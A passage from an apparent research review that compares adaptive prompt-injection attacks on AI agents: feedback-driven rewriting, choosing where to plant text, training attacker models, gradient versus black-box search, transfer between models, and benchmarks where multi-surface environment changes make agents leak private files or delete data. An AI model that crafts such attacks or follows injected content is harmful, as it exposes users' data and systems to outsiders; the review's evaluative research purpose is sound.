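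The researchers then tried the five highest-scoring injections on tasks that the search had not used. The injections succeeded in 65% of new AgentDojo tasks against o3-mini and 59% of new web tasks against GPT-4o, compared with 34% and 44% for the hand-written attacks. The AgentDojo test counts a task as broken if any of the five works, so an attacker who could plant only one would succeed less often. Even so, the search found wording that was not specific to the tasks it used.

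### Working out why an attempt failed

AgentVigil alters its candidates at random and keeps the better ones. *IterInject* instead diagnoses each failure before rewriting. After every attempt, a simple program checks which tools the agent called and looks for signs of a refusal. It then assigns one of four labels, each worth a number of points:

- Success (3): the agent carried out the whole target action.
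- Partial (2): the agent carried out some of it.
- Detected (1): the agent noticed the injection and refused.
- Ignored (0): the agent carried on as if the injection were not there.

The program adds a short description of what happened, such as which steps the agent completed. A language model rewrites the injection using the label, the description and the record of earlier attempts. EVA, the pop-up attack by Lu and colleagues, diagnoses failures more crudely, by checking whether the agent rejected a pop-up or overlooked it.

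IterInject also learns from one target to the next. It starts with a bank of templates from a public red-teaming competition, in which people tried to break agents. It averages the points each template earns, and on each new target it first tries the templates that did well on earlier ones. After each batch of templates, it writes a new template aimed at the most common kind of failure.

*IterInject* reports tests on four models with no defence, using 510 cases from AgentDojo and 248 from InjecAgent, an older benchmark for agents that use tools. In the table, "Fixed" means the attack that came with the benchmark.

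| Agent's model | AgentDojo: fixed | AgentDojo: AgentVigil | AgentDojo: IterInject | InjecAgent: fixed | InjecAgent: AgentVigil | InjecAgent: IterInject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 11.6% | 18.2% | 17.5% | 0.0% | 18.2% | 33.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 16.1% | 23.1% | 26.5% | 2.0% | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32.9% | 39.2% | 47.8% | 3.2% | 91.5% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 26.3% | 29.0% | 32.4% | 3.6% | 53.6% | 64.5% |

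Both adaptive methods beat the fixed attacks everywhere, and by a much larger margin on InjecAgent, where the fixed attack hardly works on these models. The evidence that diagnosis beats random alteration is weaker. IterInject did clearly better than AgentVigil in some of the eight comparisons, but tied or lost slightly in three.

The researchers ran an ablation, removing parts of the method to show how the parts combine. They tested Qwen3.5-27B on InjecAgent cases where one harmful action is enough and on cases where the agent has to collect private data and then send it out.

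| Version of the attack | One harmful action | Collect and send data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Rewriting only | 18.3% | 10.9% |
| Templates only | 24.2% | 18.8% |
| Templates and rewriting | 66.7% | 34.4% |
| Full method, with the history of attempts | 69.2% | 60.2% |

Combining templates and rewriting gave a much larger gain than the sum of their separate gains, perhaps because rewriting needs a reasonable starting point. The history made little difference to success on single actions but nearly doubled it on two-step attacks. The history shows which step worked last time, so the rewriting model can keep that part and change the other.

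The researchers also tried IterInject on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It fully succeeded on 5 of 9 targets, while a plain instruction and a disguised instruction written in a single attempt each fully succeeded on 1. IterInject's five successes were all three targets that involved leaking information and two of the three that involved making the agent run something once. It only partly succeeded on the three that involved changing files.

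This result is not much evidence about how well Claude models resist attack, because Claude Code was running MiniMax-M2.1. The researchers also set the agent to approve every permission request automatically, which removed one of the product's main protections. *IterInject* suggests that permission boundaries explain why the agent resisted running a local command, but this explanation is hard to reconcile with automatic approval.

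The researchers also examined the internals of Qwen3.5-27B to see what the rewriting had changed. In a band of middle-to-late layers, attention to the injection was higher in successful attacks than in failed ones, and rewriting tended to increase it. Blocking attention to the injection in those layers stopped 9 of 28 successful attacks, compared with 4 when it was blocked in earlier layers and 3 in later ones. The black-box search seems to have found a way to increase this attention without access to the model's internals. But the other 19 attacks still worked, so attention in those layers is at most part of the explanation.

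In *AdapTools*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) diagnose failures in more detail by reading the reasoning that the agent writes before it acts. They found that agents usually refused because they judged an instruction risky, a distraction, or unrelated to the user's task. An analysing model uses the stated reason to revise the attack strategy. The method stores successful strategies in a library and later merges similar ones so that they apply to more tasks.

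On a new set of tasks covering 277 attack tools, AdapTools succeeded in 26.1% of cases against GPT-4.1, compared with 12.0% for the best earlier method. The researchers rebuilt that earlier method because its code was not public, so the gap may partly reflect differences between their version and the original. On InjecAgent, AdapTools led by only 3.6 percentage points.

Part of AdapTools' advantage also comes from knowledge that an ordinary stranger lacks. It picks a harmful tool that resembles the one the agent would probably use next. Without this step, the success rate on GPT-4.1 was 21.4%. The step requires access to the agent's latest tool call, which the operator of a third-party server might see but someone posting a review would not. Reading the agent's reasoning gives a similar advantage, and it requires an agent whose reasoning is visible, at least to practise on.

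### Choosing where to inject

Rewriting an injection doesn't help if the agent never reads it. MobileProbe dealt with this on phones by following each agent's own route through a task. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Rose and colleagues, 2026) does the same for agents that browse the web, and also uses each failure to decide whether the problem was the injection's location or its wording.

MUZZLE first lets the agent do its task undisturbed and records the pages it visits. A language model then ranks the places where an outsider could add text by how likely the agent is to see them, what access the attacker would need, and how much text fits. MUZZLE puts a placeholder in the top-ranked place and runs the task again to see where the placeholder appears in the model's input. It can then test many wordings without repeating the whole task, by replacing the placeholder with each one and resending the single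 request that contained it. It runs the full task only with wordings that look promising in this test.

If a full run fails, MUZZLE checks whether the injection reached the agent, since the failure alone doesn't show this. If the agent read the injection but continued its task, MUZZLE rewrites the text. If the injection never appeared, or appeared only in part, MUZZLE moves to the next place on the list.

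Syros and colleagues tested this in a sandbox with four web applications: a code-hosting site, a forum, a classified-ads site and a database manager. They report 44 distinct attacks, but according to their tables, 44 is the number of successful runs out of 100, across 20 combinations of agent and attacker's goal. At least one run succeeded in 19 of the 20 combinations, which is probably a better measure of how broadly the method works. In two scenarios, text on one site led the agent to log in to a different site and delete something there.

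In the main set of 55 runs, which used GPT-4o, the agent adopted the attacker's goal 43 times but completed it only 18 times. It often returned to the user's task partway through, especially before an irreversible action, and it never finished the long form that one goal required.

A small ablation suggests that the injection's location and wording both matter. The attack tried to make the agent add a stranger to a software project, with five runs for each version and no revision after failure. Injections in a random location or in the title of a bug report never worked. In the locations MUZZLE chose, its own wording worked in two of five runs, while a plain instruction and a standard template never worked. The title test was not quite fair, because every injection exceeded the title's character limit.

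Repeated rounds doubled the number of successes. Of the 18 in the main set, 9 came in the first round, 5 more after one revision and the other 4 later. The late successes included both cases in which an injection on the classified-ads site led the agent to delete a table in the database manager.

Syros and colleagues also reran attacks that had already worked once, and these succeeded in 86.7% of new runs, compared with 20% for a fixed template from an earlier benchmark. Because of that selection, the 86.7% measures how reliably a successful attack works again, not how often a new search will succeed. The search also requires more access than a stranger on the web would have, since MUZZLE reads all the traffic between the agent and its model. An attacker could get this access by running a copy of the agent locally, then plant the finished injection through an ordinary user account.

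### Training a model to write the attacks

The methods described so far use off-the-shelf language models to write injections, and they improve the input to those models. Other methods train the attacking model itself, updating its weights based on the results of its attempts.

*AdvAgent* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. The researchers had a language model write many injections, tried them on a web agent and sorted them into successes and failures. They then trained an attacker in two stages. The attacker first learned to imitate the successes. It then learned from both successes and failures through direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to write the preferred of two texts and less likely to write the other. In the second stage, the attacker can learn small differences in wording that determine whether an attack works, which it might miss through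 imitation alone.

The trained attacker succeeded on 97.5% of 440 web tasks against an agent built on GPT-4V, a model from 2023. The setting also favoured the attacker, which could edit the page's code, including parts the browser does not display, and placed the text at the element the agent was about to use. It only had to change one detail of an action the agent was already taking, such as which company's shares to buy. Syros and colleagues note that the test used frozen copies of pages, so it did not measure whether an attack could steer an agent through several steps on a working site.

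Chen and colleagues developed AutoInject, which trains a small attacking model with 1.5 billion parameters during the attack itself. It starts afresh on each pair of user task and attacker's goal, and stops when it succeeds or has used 260 attempts. Each candidate x earns a reward:

R = α · r_sec + β · r_util + γ · r_pref

Here r_sec records whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal, and r_util whether it also completed the user's task. An attacker who cannot observe the user's task can leave r_util out. The third term, r_pref, provides information even when both x and the best candidate so far, x*, have failed. It is a second language model's estimate of the probability that x is more likely to succeed than x*. This estimate is only an educated guess, because the second model judges the text without seeing how the agent reacted to it.

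The attacking model writes candidates in groups of K. Its training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each candidate's reward with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes the model more likely to write candidates with a positive A and less likely to write those with a negative A. It also limits how far each update can move the model. If the reward depended only on r_sec and every candidate failed, all the rewards would be equal, every numerator would be zero, and the model would learn nothing. Adding r_pref gives the candidates different rewards, so the model can learn even when every candidate in a group fails.

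On the full AgentDojo suite, AutoInject succeeded in 58.0% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 23.6% for the best fixed template. The figures were 48.0% and 20.5% against GPT-4.1-nano, and 11.5% and 1.6% against GPT-5-nano. The GPT-5-nano agent also completed more of its users' tasks under attack (90.2%) than without an attack (80.4%). This increase probably comes from repeated attempts, not from the attack making the agent better at its job. AutoInject rewards completing the user's task and can try each case up to 260 times, so it has many chances to find a run in which the agent completes both the user's task and the attacker's.

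AutoInject's lead over other search methods is smaller. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, AutoInject had a 42.5% success rate, while an evolutionary search, which keeps altering its best candidates, had 40.0%. On another small model the two tied at 35%. The gap was larger on AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-5-nano, where AutoInject succeeded in 36.6% of cases and the evolutionary search in 13.9%. Chen and colleagues wrote their own version of the evolutionary search because Nasr and colleagues, who developed it, had not released their code.

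### Why black-box search did better than gradients

All of these methods work without access to the model's weights. Hofer and colleagues tested how much this limits the attacker by comparing two methods first developed for jailbreaking. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) has full access to the model. It surrounds a fixed command with 30 tokens and uses the model's gradients to decide which tokens to replace to make a chosen reply more likely. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) is a black-box method. An attacking model writes several versions of the injection at a time, a second model scores them, and the search expands the best ones in a tree.

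The comparison used 80 pairs of a user task and an attacker's goal, 20 from each part of AgentDojo. In the single-task version, the attacker knows the user's exact request. In the universal version, one piece of text has to work across many tasks. The table shows success rates on Qwen3-4B.

| Method | Single-task | Universal |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 23.0% | 24.1% |
| TAP, with GPT-5 writing the attacks | 44.6% | 45.2% |
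| TAP, with GPT-5-mini writing the attacks | 36.6% | 10.7% |

The black-box method did about twice as well with a strong attacking model as with a weaker one, and with the weaker one, universal TAP fell well below GCG. So the finding is that an attacker with a capable language model did better than one with gradients, which is narrower than a claim that black-box attacks beat white-box ones. It also rests on a single small target model, because the researchers could not run TAP on their other open model and had no access to GPT-5's gradients. The choice of attacking model affects comparisons between papers too. Chen and colleagues report that AutoInject did better than TAP, but the TAP figure they use, 36.6%, is the same as the result with GPT-5-mini as the attacking model. With GPT-5, TAP reached 44.6%, slightly above AutoInject's 42.5%.

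GCG did poorly partly because its gradients were of little use. When Hofer and colleagues chose tokens at random instead of using the gradient, and kept everything else the same, the success rate on a subset of tasks was about 33%, compared with 25% with the gradient. A gradient predicts the effect of a tiny change, and swapping one token for another is a larger change.

Chen and colleagues blame the objective instead. GCG makes the model more likely to write that it will take an action, but the model can write this without making the right tool call. That may be part of the problem, but when Hofer and colleagues targeted the tool call directly, the attack worked less well, perhaps because the exact format of a call is long and easy to get wrong.

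Hofer and colleagues favour the explanation that an injection's meaning matters more than its exact tokens. GCG can only add fragments around a fixed command, while TAP can rewrite the whole text. The attacks that worked on GPT-5 support this explanation. Injections that simply claimed authority often worked on Qwen3-4B but mostly failed on GPT-5. The few injections that succeeded on GPT-5 looked like ordinary content for the user's task.

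TAP achieved these results even though its scoring model often labelled failed attacks as successful. Only 52% of the attacks it judged successful on Qwen3-4B had worked, and only 29% on GPT-5. Some attacking models also refused to write injections, and a few wrote injections that warned the agent not to trust them. TAP's 5% success rate on GPT-5 might well have been higher with a more accurate scoring model and an attacking model that reliably wrote usable injections.

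### Transfer between models

An attacker who cannot safely practise on the real target may practise on a different model and hope that the attack transfers. Hofer and colleagues used 20 task pairs to test whether GCG attacks that had worked on Qwen3-4B would also work, unchanged, on seven other models.

| Model | Single-task attacks | Universal attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
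| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

The attacks kept between a third and three quarters of their success on other Qwen models, even one almost sixty times larger, but nearly all of them failed on models outside the Qwen family. Size alone therefore does not explain the drop. Models in one family share much of their training, and the odd token strings that GCG finds may depend on quirks of that training.

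Injections written in ordinary language might transfer better, but Hofer and colleagues did not test whether TAP's attacks do. The results for AgentVigil are mixed. Injections developed against o3-mini succeeded in 43% of new AgentDojo tasks on GPT-4o-mini, but in only 19% on GPT-4o and 4% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AgentDojo's hand-written attacks did better on the last two models, at 25% and 8%. Injections developed against GPT-4o on the web benchmark succeeded in 67% of new tasks on a Gemini model, but again did worse than hand-written ones on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Wang, Siu and colleagues suspect that Claude was more vulnerable to simple attacks than to elaborate ones. If so, optimising an attack against one company's model can make it less effective against another's.

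Chen and colleagues found that transfer can also vary greatly with the choice of tasks. They trained AutoInject's attacks on GPT-5-nano and tested them on Gemini 2.5 Flash. With one fixed goal across 16 banking tasks, 1.7% of the attacks succeeded. Across eight task pairs from all four parts of AgentDojo, 55.8% succeeded, but the share of user tasks the agent completed fell from 50% to under 7%, which users would probably notice. On GPT-4o-mini, the success rates in the same two tests were 45.0% and 48.3%. These results show that attacks can transfer between different companies' models, but the tests included too few task pairs to show how often this happens.

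In the fixed-goal test, AutoInject matched or beat RL-Hammer, which trains a single attacker for reuse on new tasks, even though transfer should have been RL-Hammer's strength. Both methods had success rates below 10% on three of the four models in that test. For an outsider attacking a frontier model, practising on a freely available model looks like a poor substitute for practising on the target.

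### What a search costs, and where it adds little

The methods need very different amounts of effort, and the cheapest in attempts often need the richest feedback.

| Method | Typical search effort | What the attacker observes |
|---|---|---|
| AgentVigil | 30 new candidates on AgentDojo, each tried on a sample of tasks | Success or failure |
| IterInject | About 2.7 rewrites per target on Qwen3.5-27B | The agent's visible actions and replies |
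| AdapTools | Up to 5 rounds per task while building its library | The agent's written reasoning |
| MUZZLE | Up to 6 rounds per goal | All traffic between agent and model |
| AutoInject | Up to 260 attempts per task pair | Success or failure, and optionally whether the user's task succeeded |
| TAP | Roughly 100 candidates per run | The agent's replies and tool calls |
| GCG | About 205,000 candidates per run | The model's weights |

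All of these methods except GCG need only modest computing time. Hofer and colleagues report about 0.6 hours for a single-task TAP run and 1.5 hours for GCG on a high-end graphics processor. For universal attacks, TAP took 2.4 hours and GCG took 21.9. One successful MUZZLE run took about 15 minutes, more than a third of which was spent setting up and resetting the test websites.

For an attacker working against a live system, the number of attempts matters more than computing time. The invoice thief gets one attempt per payment run, so AutoInject's 260 attempts would take five years if payments run weekly. IterInject's two or three rewrites would take less than a month, but the thief would need to see what the assistant did each time. Practising on a private copy removes both problems if the attacker knows which model and software the target uses.

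Budgets also affect how methods compare. *Conartist* (2026), a newer adaptive attack on agents that operate computers, uses an adapted version of MUZZLE as a baseline and allows it three attempts and three places per case. That limit may not affect MUZZLE much, since 16 of the 18 successes in its own main tests came within three rounds. A similar limit would severely weaken AutoInject, which learns gradually.

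A more elaborate search helps least when the target is easy to attack. Chen and colleagues tested AutoInject on AgentDojo's banking tasks with both its training and its comparison model removed, leaving a small language model that writes many candidates and keeps the best. This reduced version succeeded in 90.5% of cases against GPT-4.1-nano, compared with 97.7% for the full method. Against the more resistant GPT-5-nano, the full method raised the success rate from 17.4% to 36.6%.

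More rounds also bring diminishing returns. While AdapTools was building its library, its success rate rose from about 35% after one round to over 80%, but barely improved after the fifth. Hofer and colleagues suggest that several fresh starts may be a better use of effort than one long search. This is consistent with their results on GPT-5, where the success rate rose from about 5% to 30% when any of four attempts could count.

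Against some targets, none of the search methods tested did better than the fixed attack. Against GLM-5.1 in AgentDojo, the fixed attack, AgentVigil and IterInject each succeeded in 2.1% of cases in the office tasks and 1.3% in the travel tasks. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes stopped attacks by asking the user a question before acting, which a search for better wording may not prevent. But a failed search is weak evidence that an agent is safe. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 as the attacking model, the success rate of universal TAP against the same GPT-5 agent rose from 0.4% to 4.7%.

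## What happens when the whole environment changes during a long task?

Most of the searches described so far revise only one piece of text. An attacker might instead change several parts of an agent's environment over several rounds, while the user's task stays the same. This approach, called environment evolution, matters most in long tasks, where an agent reads dozens of files and later rereads much of what it wrote.

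### How harmless changes add up

Suppose the bookkeeper asks the assistant to publish a monthly summary of paid invoices on a page that suppliers can see. Someone has added a section for supporting documents to the report template and added the payroll file to the list of those documents. Neither edit contains a command, and either could be a colleague's routine work, but an assistant that follows both will publish everyone's salary.

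A filter that examines each document separately would find little wrong with either edit. The assistant may miss the problem too, especially in a long task. *AgentDoG2* (2026), a study of long agent tasks from Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, explains that as the history grows, the agent finds it harder to retrieve the user's original requirements and relies more on its own earlier conclusions. In a scheduling task, for example, an early check of people's availability determines which time the agent books and, many actions later, whether it considers the job done. If the result of that check is wrong, every later step can still appear to bring the task closer to completion.

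*OpenART Arena* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports related patterns in runs where agents leaked private data. Sometimes an agent noticed a risk, put off the decision, and later took the finished state of a document as evidence that it was safe. Sometimes it checked a file once and did not check again when equivalent content appeared in a place it trusted. In other runs, the agent's plan stayed the same but a file or tool named in it changed, so a sensible step now did something else. In all of these cases, the environment can change between the agent's judgement that something is safe and the action that relies on it.

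### A fixed task in a changing environment

Chen and colleagues built OpenART, a platform that tests agents on long tasks while an attacker changes their environment. Each scenario includes a harmless request, such as preparing a weekly report on changes to a company's cloud systems, a workflow that shows an agent can carry it out, and an environment of files, records and tools. It also has a hidden safety contract, which lists the files that must stay private and exact strings of text from them. An evaluator program looks for those strings in whatever the agent publishes, uploads or sends, so OpenART counts only leaks as unsafe outcomes, not other harms such as bad payments or deleted databases.

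A language model wrote the scenarios, drawing on 589,742 tools, skills and service connectors from public sources. Chen and colleagues kept a scenario only if it ran correctly and its evaluator returned 0 for a safe test outcome and 1 for an unsafe one. They sent failed scenarios back to the model for repair. This produced 10,513 scenarios in 50 fields of work, including banking, recruitment and public health. People who checked a sample of the evaluators judged 99.3% of them correct.

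The scenarios are much longer than those in earlier tests. A successful run takes a median of 97 tool calls, compared with 2 in AgentDojo and 15 in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), which searches for injections across several surfaces. The longest chain in which each call depends on the previous one has a median length of 32 calls. However, Chen and colleagues gave the scenario-writing model a target level of complexity, so these figures reflect that target rather than how long office work usually takes.

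The attacker may change up to eight parts of what the agent can read, depending on which of them the agent's software has. The user's request, the safety contract, the model and the software stay fixed.

| What the attacker may change | Agents, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Workspace: reports, source records, queues, documents for publication | 15 |
| Instruction files, which hold standing guidance outside the user's request | 15 |
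| Tools on the agent's own machine | 15 |
| Services connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to other software | 15 |
| Skills | 13 |
| Short-term memory, such as the conversation so far | 5 |
| Long-term memory, which lasts from one task to the next | 4 |
| The agent's plan or checklist for the current task | 2 |

An attack proceeds in rounds. At the start of round t, the attacker sees the permitted parts of the environment eₜ and has a memory Cₜ of earlier rounds. It proposes a set of changes Δₜ. A filter Π removes any change that the agent's software does not allow, leaving

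mₜ = Π(Δₜ)

The agent then carries out the user's task q in the changed environment. This produces a trajectory τₜ and leaves the environment in a new state, eₜ₊₁. The evaluator E scores the result:

Yₜ = E(q, τₜ, eₜ₊₁)

The attacker adds the score to its memory and begins the next round from eₜ₊₁. Because q and E never change, any rise in the score must come from changes to the environment or chance variation in the agent's behavior.

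### What the search learns from feedback

Any search method could propose the changes. Chen and colleagues provide one called the Evolutionary Markov Hypergraph Attack (EMHA). It follows the general loop of proposing, testing and scoring changes, but plans several dependent changes at a time.

EMHA represents an attack as an ordered set of subgoals, which are conditions in the environment, such as a certain tool being available. Each possible change requires one or more subgoals to be met already and brings about one or more others, so the plan is a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join more than two points. At each step, EMHA chooses among the changes whose requirements are met, favouring those that have led to good results before. A language model turns the chosen sequence into actual edits. The model's weights never change, so everything EMHA learns is stored in its record of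 past rounds.

After each round, EMHA has to work out which of several changes deserves the credit. It first calculates how much the round improved on the best score so far:

δₜ = (best score up to and including round t) − (best score before round t)

It then divides δₜ among the changes in the sequence, which raises the estimated value of early changes that only made later ones possible. This works well only if the evaluator gives intermediate scores. If every score were 0 or 1, δₜ would be zero until the first leak, and there would be no credit to divide.

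EMHA also sorts past attacks into types by features such as which parts of the environment they change. It archives the best attack of each type and varies them to build new plans. The archive keeps the search from narrowing to a single idea too early, much as AgentVigil's tree does for the wording of injections.

### Results and ablations

Chen and colleagues paired 15 agent programs with five models and ran EMHA on all 75 combinations. They report a strict ASR, which counts an attack as successful only if the evaluator finds a leak and a second model, GLM-5.2, agrees. Across all combinations, the strict ASR was 85.0%. The table also shows how many tasks the agents completed in the unaltered scenarios.

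| Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Strict ASR | Lowest and highest ASR among the 15 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.2% | 59.2% | 38.2% to 65.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 85.0% | 87.9% | 62.3% to 93.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.0% | 88.5% | 61.2% to 100.0% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 80.8% | 94.6% | 66.6% to 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 82.9% | 94.7% | 66.7% to 99.5% |

Claude Opus 4.8 completed the most tasks and leaked the least, so its lower rate does not come from giving up early. Aider, a coding agent, had the lowest ASR with every model, but it also completed the fewest tasks (70.7% on average), and an agent that doesn't finish a report cannot publish private data in it.

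Chen and colleagues tested which parts of the attack mattered by limiting or removing them one at a time, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the same attack budget each time.

| Version of the attack | Strict ASR |
|---|---|
| Full EMHA | 94.7% |
| Changes to the workspace only | 92.5% |
| All surfaces, without shared credit | 92.1% |
| All surfaces, without the archive | 90.8% |
| Changes to instruction files only | 81.6% |
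| Changes to MCP services only | 73.1% |
| Changes to tools only | 71.4% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that coordinated changes across surfaces work better than changes to any one of them, though the gain over changing the workspace alone was only 2.2 percentage points. The gain may be larger on a more resistant target, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro left little room for improvement. In tests with *DTap*, combining surfaces raised the ASR on GPT-5.2 from 50.1% to as much as 65.6%.

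A comparison on GPT-5.5 gives stronger evidence for environment evolution. Chen and colleagues sorted the scenarios into five equal groups by complexity and compared full EMHA with a version that could change only instruction files. Full EMHA did better by 1.8 to 2.7 points in the simplest group and by 17.2 to 17.6 points in the most complex. The pattern was clear when they measured complexity by the number of tool calls or the length of dependent chains, but weaker when they used the number of file formats or of steps that could run in parallel. A test of only short tasks would therefore have shown little advantage from changing the rest of the environment.

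This comparison does not establish why the advantage grows. A long scenario gives the agent more chances to lose track of what is private, but it also contains more files for the attacker to edit.

### How much depends on the agent's software

The same model can be safer in one agent program than in another, because the program controls what the model reads, in what order, and what it keeps in memory. Chen and colleagues attribute 73.6% of the variation in attack success rate (ASR) to the model and 25.2% to the agent program. Their more cautious figure for the agent program is 7.6 percentage points, because the model and the rate of completed tasks together explain 91.3% of the variation, and adding the identity of the agent program raises this to 98.9%.

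The two estimates for agent software differ mainly because of Aider. Its average ASR was 59.1%, while the other 14 agents each averaged between 79% and 90%. Recalculating from the published results without Aider cuts the software's share from about 25% to under 7%. The model's share also depends heavily on one outlier, Claude Opus 4.8, which accounts for about three quarters of the variation between models.

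The number of surfaces the attacker could change does not explain why attacks succeeded more often against some agents than others. OpenClaw exposed seven of the eight surfaces and had an average attack success rate of 79.1%, while Copilot CLI exposed five and averaged 89.1%.

Other studies also find differences between agent programs. *Trojan Horse* (Yang, Hou et al., 2026) hid malicious code in software projects and adapted it to each coding agent it attacked. Its overall ASR was 65% against Claude Code, 74% against OpenClaw and 75% against DeepSeek's agent program. *ClawSafety* (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two programs and measured an ASR of 40.0% in OpenClaw and 48.6% in Nanobot. OpenART found a similar gap for Claude Opus 4.8, with an ASR of 52.5% in OpenClaw and 61.7% in Nanobot. The most effective type of attack also differed by program. Sonnet 4.6 was most vulnerable to malicious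 skills in OpenClaw but to email in Nanobot.

The effect can be much larger when the user is the attacker. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) used an adaptive jailbreak to make harmful requests to GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on 2% of requests when the model ran alone and on 38% to 60% when it ran inside one of five scientific agents. Refusing a user's harmful request is a different ability from resisting a misleading environment, but the experiment shows that results from testing a model alone may not carry over to an agent built on it.

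### The delay before the unsafe action

Chen and colleagues examined 10,000 trajectories and counted the actions between an agent's first reading of changed material and its first unsafe output. The median was 37 actions, and the middle half of the counts fell between 20 and 66. Agents typically first read something the attacker had changed 23% of the way through a run and produced the leak at 64%.

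Anyone who reviews only the last few actions before a leak would usually miss where it began. But the figure does not show that the attack lay dormant for 37 actions. OpenART's workflows gather sources first and publish near the end, and a leak can hardly happen before the agent publishes something. An agent that read an altered file early would therefore show a long delay even if it made its mistake just before publishing. It may also have read other altered files, or the same one again, in the meantime.

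Counting steps can also make the cause seem further from the effect than it is. Hossain and Haldar (2026), in *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant*, give the example of an agent that saves a note at step 6 and reads it back at step 24, just before a sensitive action. The content is 18 steps old but only one link away. They measured both kinds of distance in 360 long trajectories, using a task suite built on AgentDojo's software. The sequence distance D_T counts steps in the order they happened. The influence distance D_I is the shortest route when recorded links, such as a saved note and its later retrieval, also count as steps. Adding links can only shorten the shortest route, so

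D_I ≤ D_T

The median distance was 23 steps by sequence and 12 by recorded links. Much of the difference came from linking each tool call to its own result, which could reasonably count as a single event. Without those links, the median gap between the two distances fell from 9 steps to 3. A larger gap did not predict that an attack would succeed. Hossain and Haldar's measure shows that a route existed, but not that the injected content caused the action. It does suggest that a check that follows stored notes and identifiers can find a connection that is hard to see in a long transcript.

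OpenART measures delays within a single task, but an attack through saved memory, like the false payment rule, can take effect in a later session. *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026) divides the chance of such an attack into two parts:

Pr(success) = Pr(plant) × Pr(trigger | plant)

The first term is the probability that the agent stores the malicious content, and the second is the probability that the content later causes harm, given that the agent stored it. An agent that stores half of what attackers offer and acts on a tenth of that has a 5% failure rate. An agent that stores a tenth and acts on half has the same failure rate but needs a different defence. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) uses four separate sessions. The attacker plants an instruction in the first, two harmless sessions follow, and the fourth gives the agent an occasion to act on it. The software deletes the conversation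 history between sessions, so the agent can know of the instruction only from its stored memory.

### What this implies for an outside attacker

The 85.0% figure applies to an attacker with much more access than the invoice thief has. EMHA receives a score from an evaluator that knows which files are private and checks everything the agent publishes. A stranger would not have that score and usually could not see the environment. EMHA can also rewrite some agents' memory, plans and conversation history, which an outsider can rarely reach directly. An attacker with that much control of someone's computer could often copy the private files without involving the agent.

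The workspace ablation partly answers this objection. Changes to ordinary documents and records alone succeeded in 92.5% of cases, so the attack does not depend on access to memory or plans. People outside a company can make some changes like these when they upload invoices, send reports or contribute to shared projects. But the workspace in OpenART includes all the source records and publication queues for a task, while the thief can add only one document to one folder. The ablation also used the evaluator's feedback and the most vulnerable of the five models. A test with one writable document, no score and a single attempt would show much more about what strangers can do, but the published ablations do not include one.

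The attacker also has several attempts, and EMHA aims for the best score in any of K rounds. The main text of *OpenART Arena* states neither K nor how often agents leaked private data when nobody attacked them. Both matter, because long tasks can go wrong without an attacker. *HINTBench* (2026) is a benchmark made up of exactly such cases, in which an agent's own errors make a run unsafe although the instructions, tools and feedback are all harmless. If an agent had a 5% chance of leaking something by accident in each run, the chance of at least one leak in ten runs would be

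1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Some of the 85.0% could therefore be accidental leaks. These are less of a problem when comparing full EMHA with changes to instruction files, since both versions had the same budget and scenarios.

The scenarios may also make leaks more likely. The model that wrote them had instructions to put private files among the public ones and not to mention prohibited actions in the user's request, so the agent has to recognise the private files from their names and contents. A careful employer would usually say what must stay confidential, and might not give the agent access to it.

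OpenART gives good evidence that agents can lose track of what is private when their environment changes during a long task, and that short tests miss this. Its results are more useful for judging the danger from a dishonest insider or a hijacked supplier account than from a stranger.

### Other tests of long attacks

*DREAM* (Lu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) also studies attacks that build up over several steps, but its attacker plays the user and sends requests to the agent directly. The attacker has a library of 1,986 small attacks across 349 simulated environments. Some attacks gather information, some alter the environment to prepare for a later step, and some cause harm. A planning model chooses the next attack using everything it has learned, including in other environments, so an account number that the agent reveals in one environment can help the attacker in another. If an attack fails,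 the planner goes back and tries a different route.

The ASR ranged from 24% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 83% for Qwen3-235B, and exceeded 70% for 8 of the 12 models tested. This ASR is the share of individual steps that succeed, although Lu and colleagues describe the results as the success of long chains of attacks. A five-step chain can include several successful steps and still miss its final aim. The results also vary with how the researchers group them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an ASR of 24% in the main results but an average of 48.3% in the breakdown by type of risk.

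Lu and colleagues also report that attacks become more severe as chains get longer, with the average score rising from about 1.5 for one step to more than 10 for five. A chain's score is the sum of the rewards for its steps, which alone could account for roughly a fivefold rise, but the rise was nearly sevenfold. However, the calculation covers only successful attacks, and if an attack failed to reach its planned length, the researchers recorded the longest part that worked. This selection weakens both that result and the finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 suffered the most severe harm when a five-step attack succeeded, because an attack that succeeds against the most resistant model is likely to be unusually strong.

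AgentLAB, by Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLAB*, is closer to an environment attack. It has 644 test cases in 28 environments and five types of attack. Two come from a malicious user, and three come mainly through the environment:

- Task injection leads the agent from the user's task to the attacker's through intermediate steps that seem to connect them.
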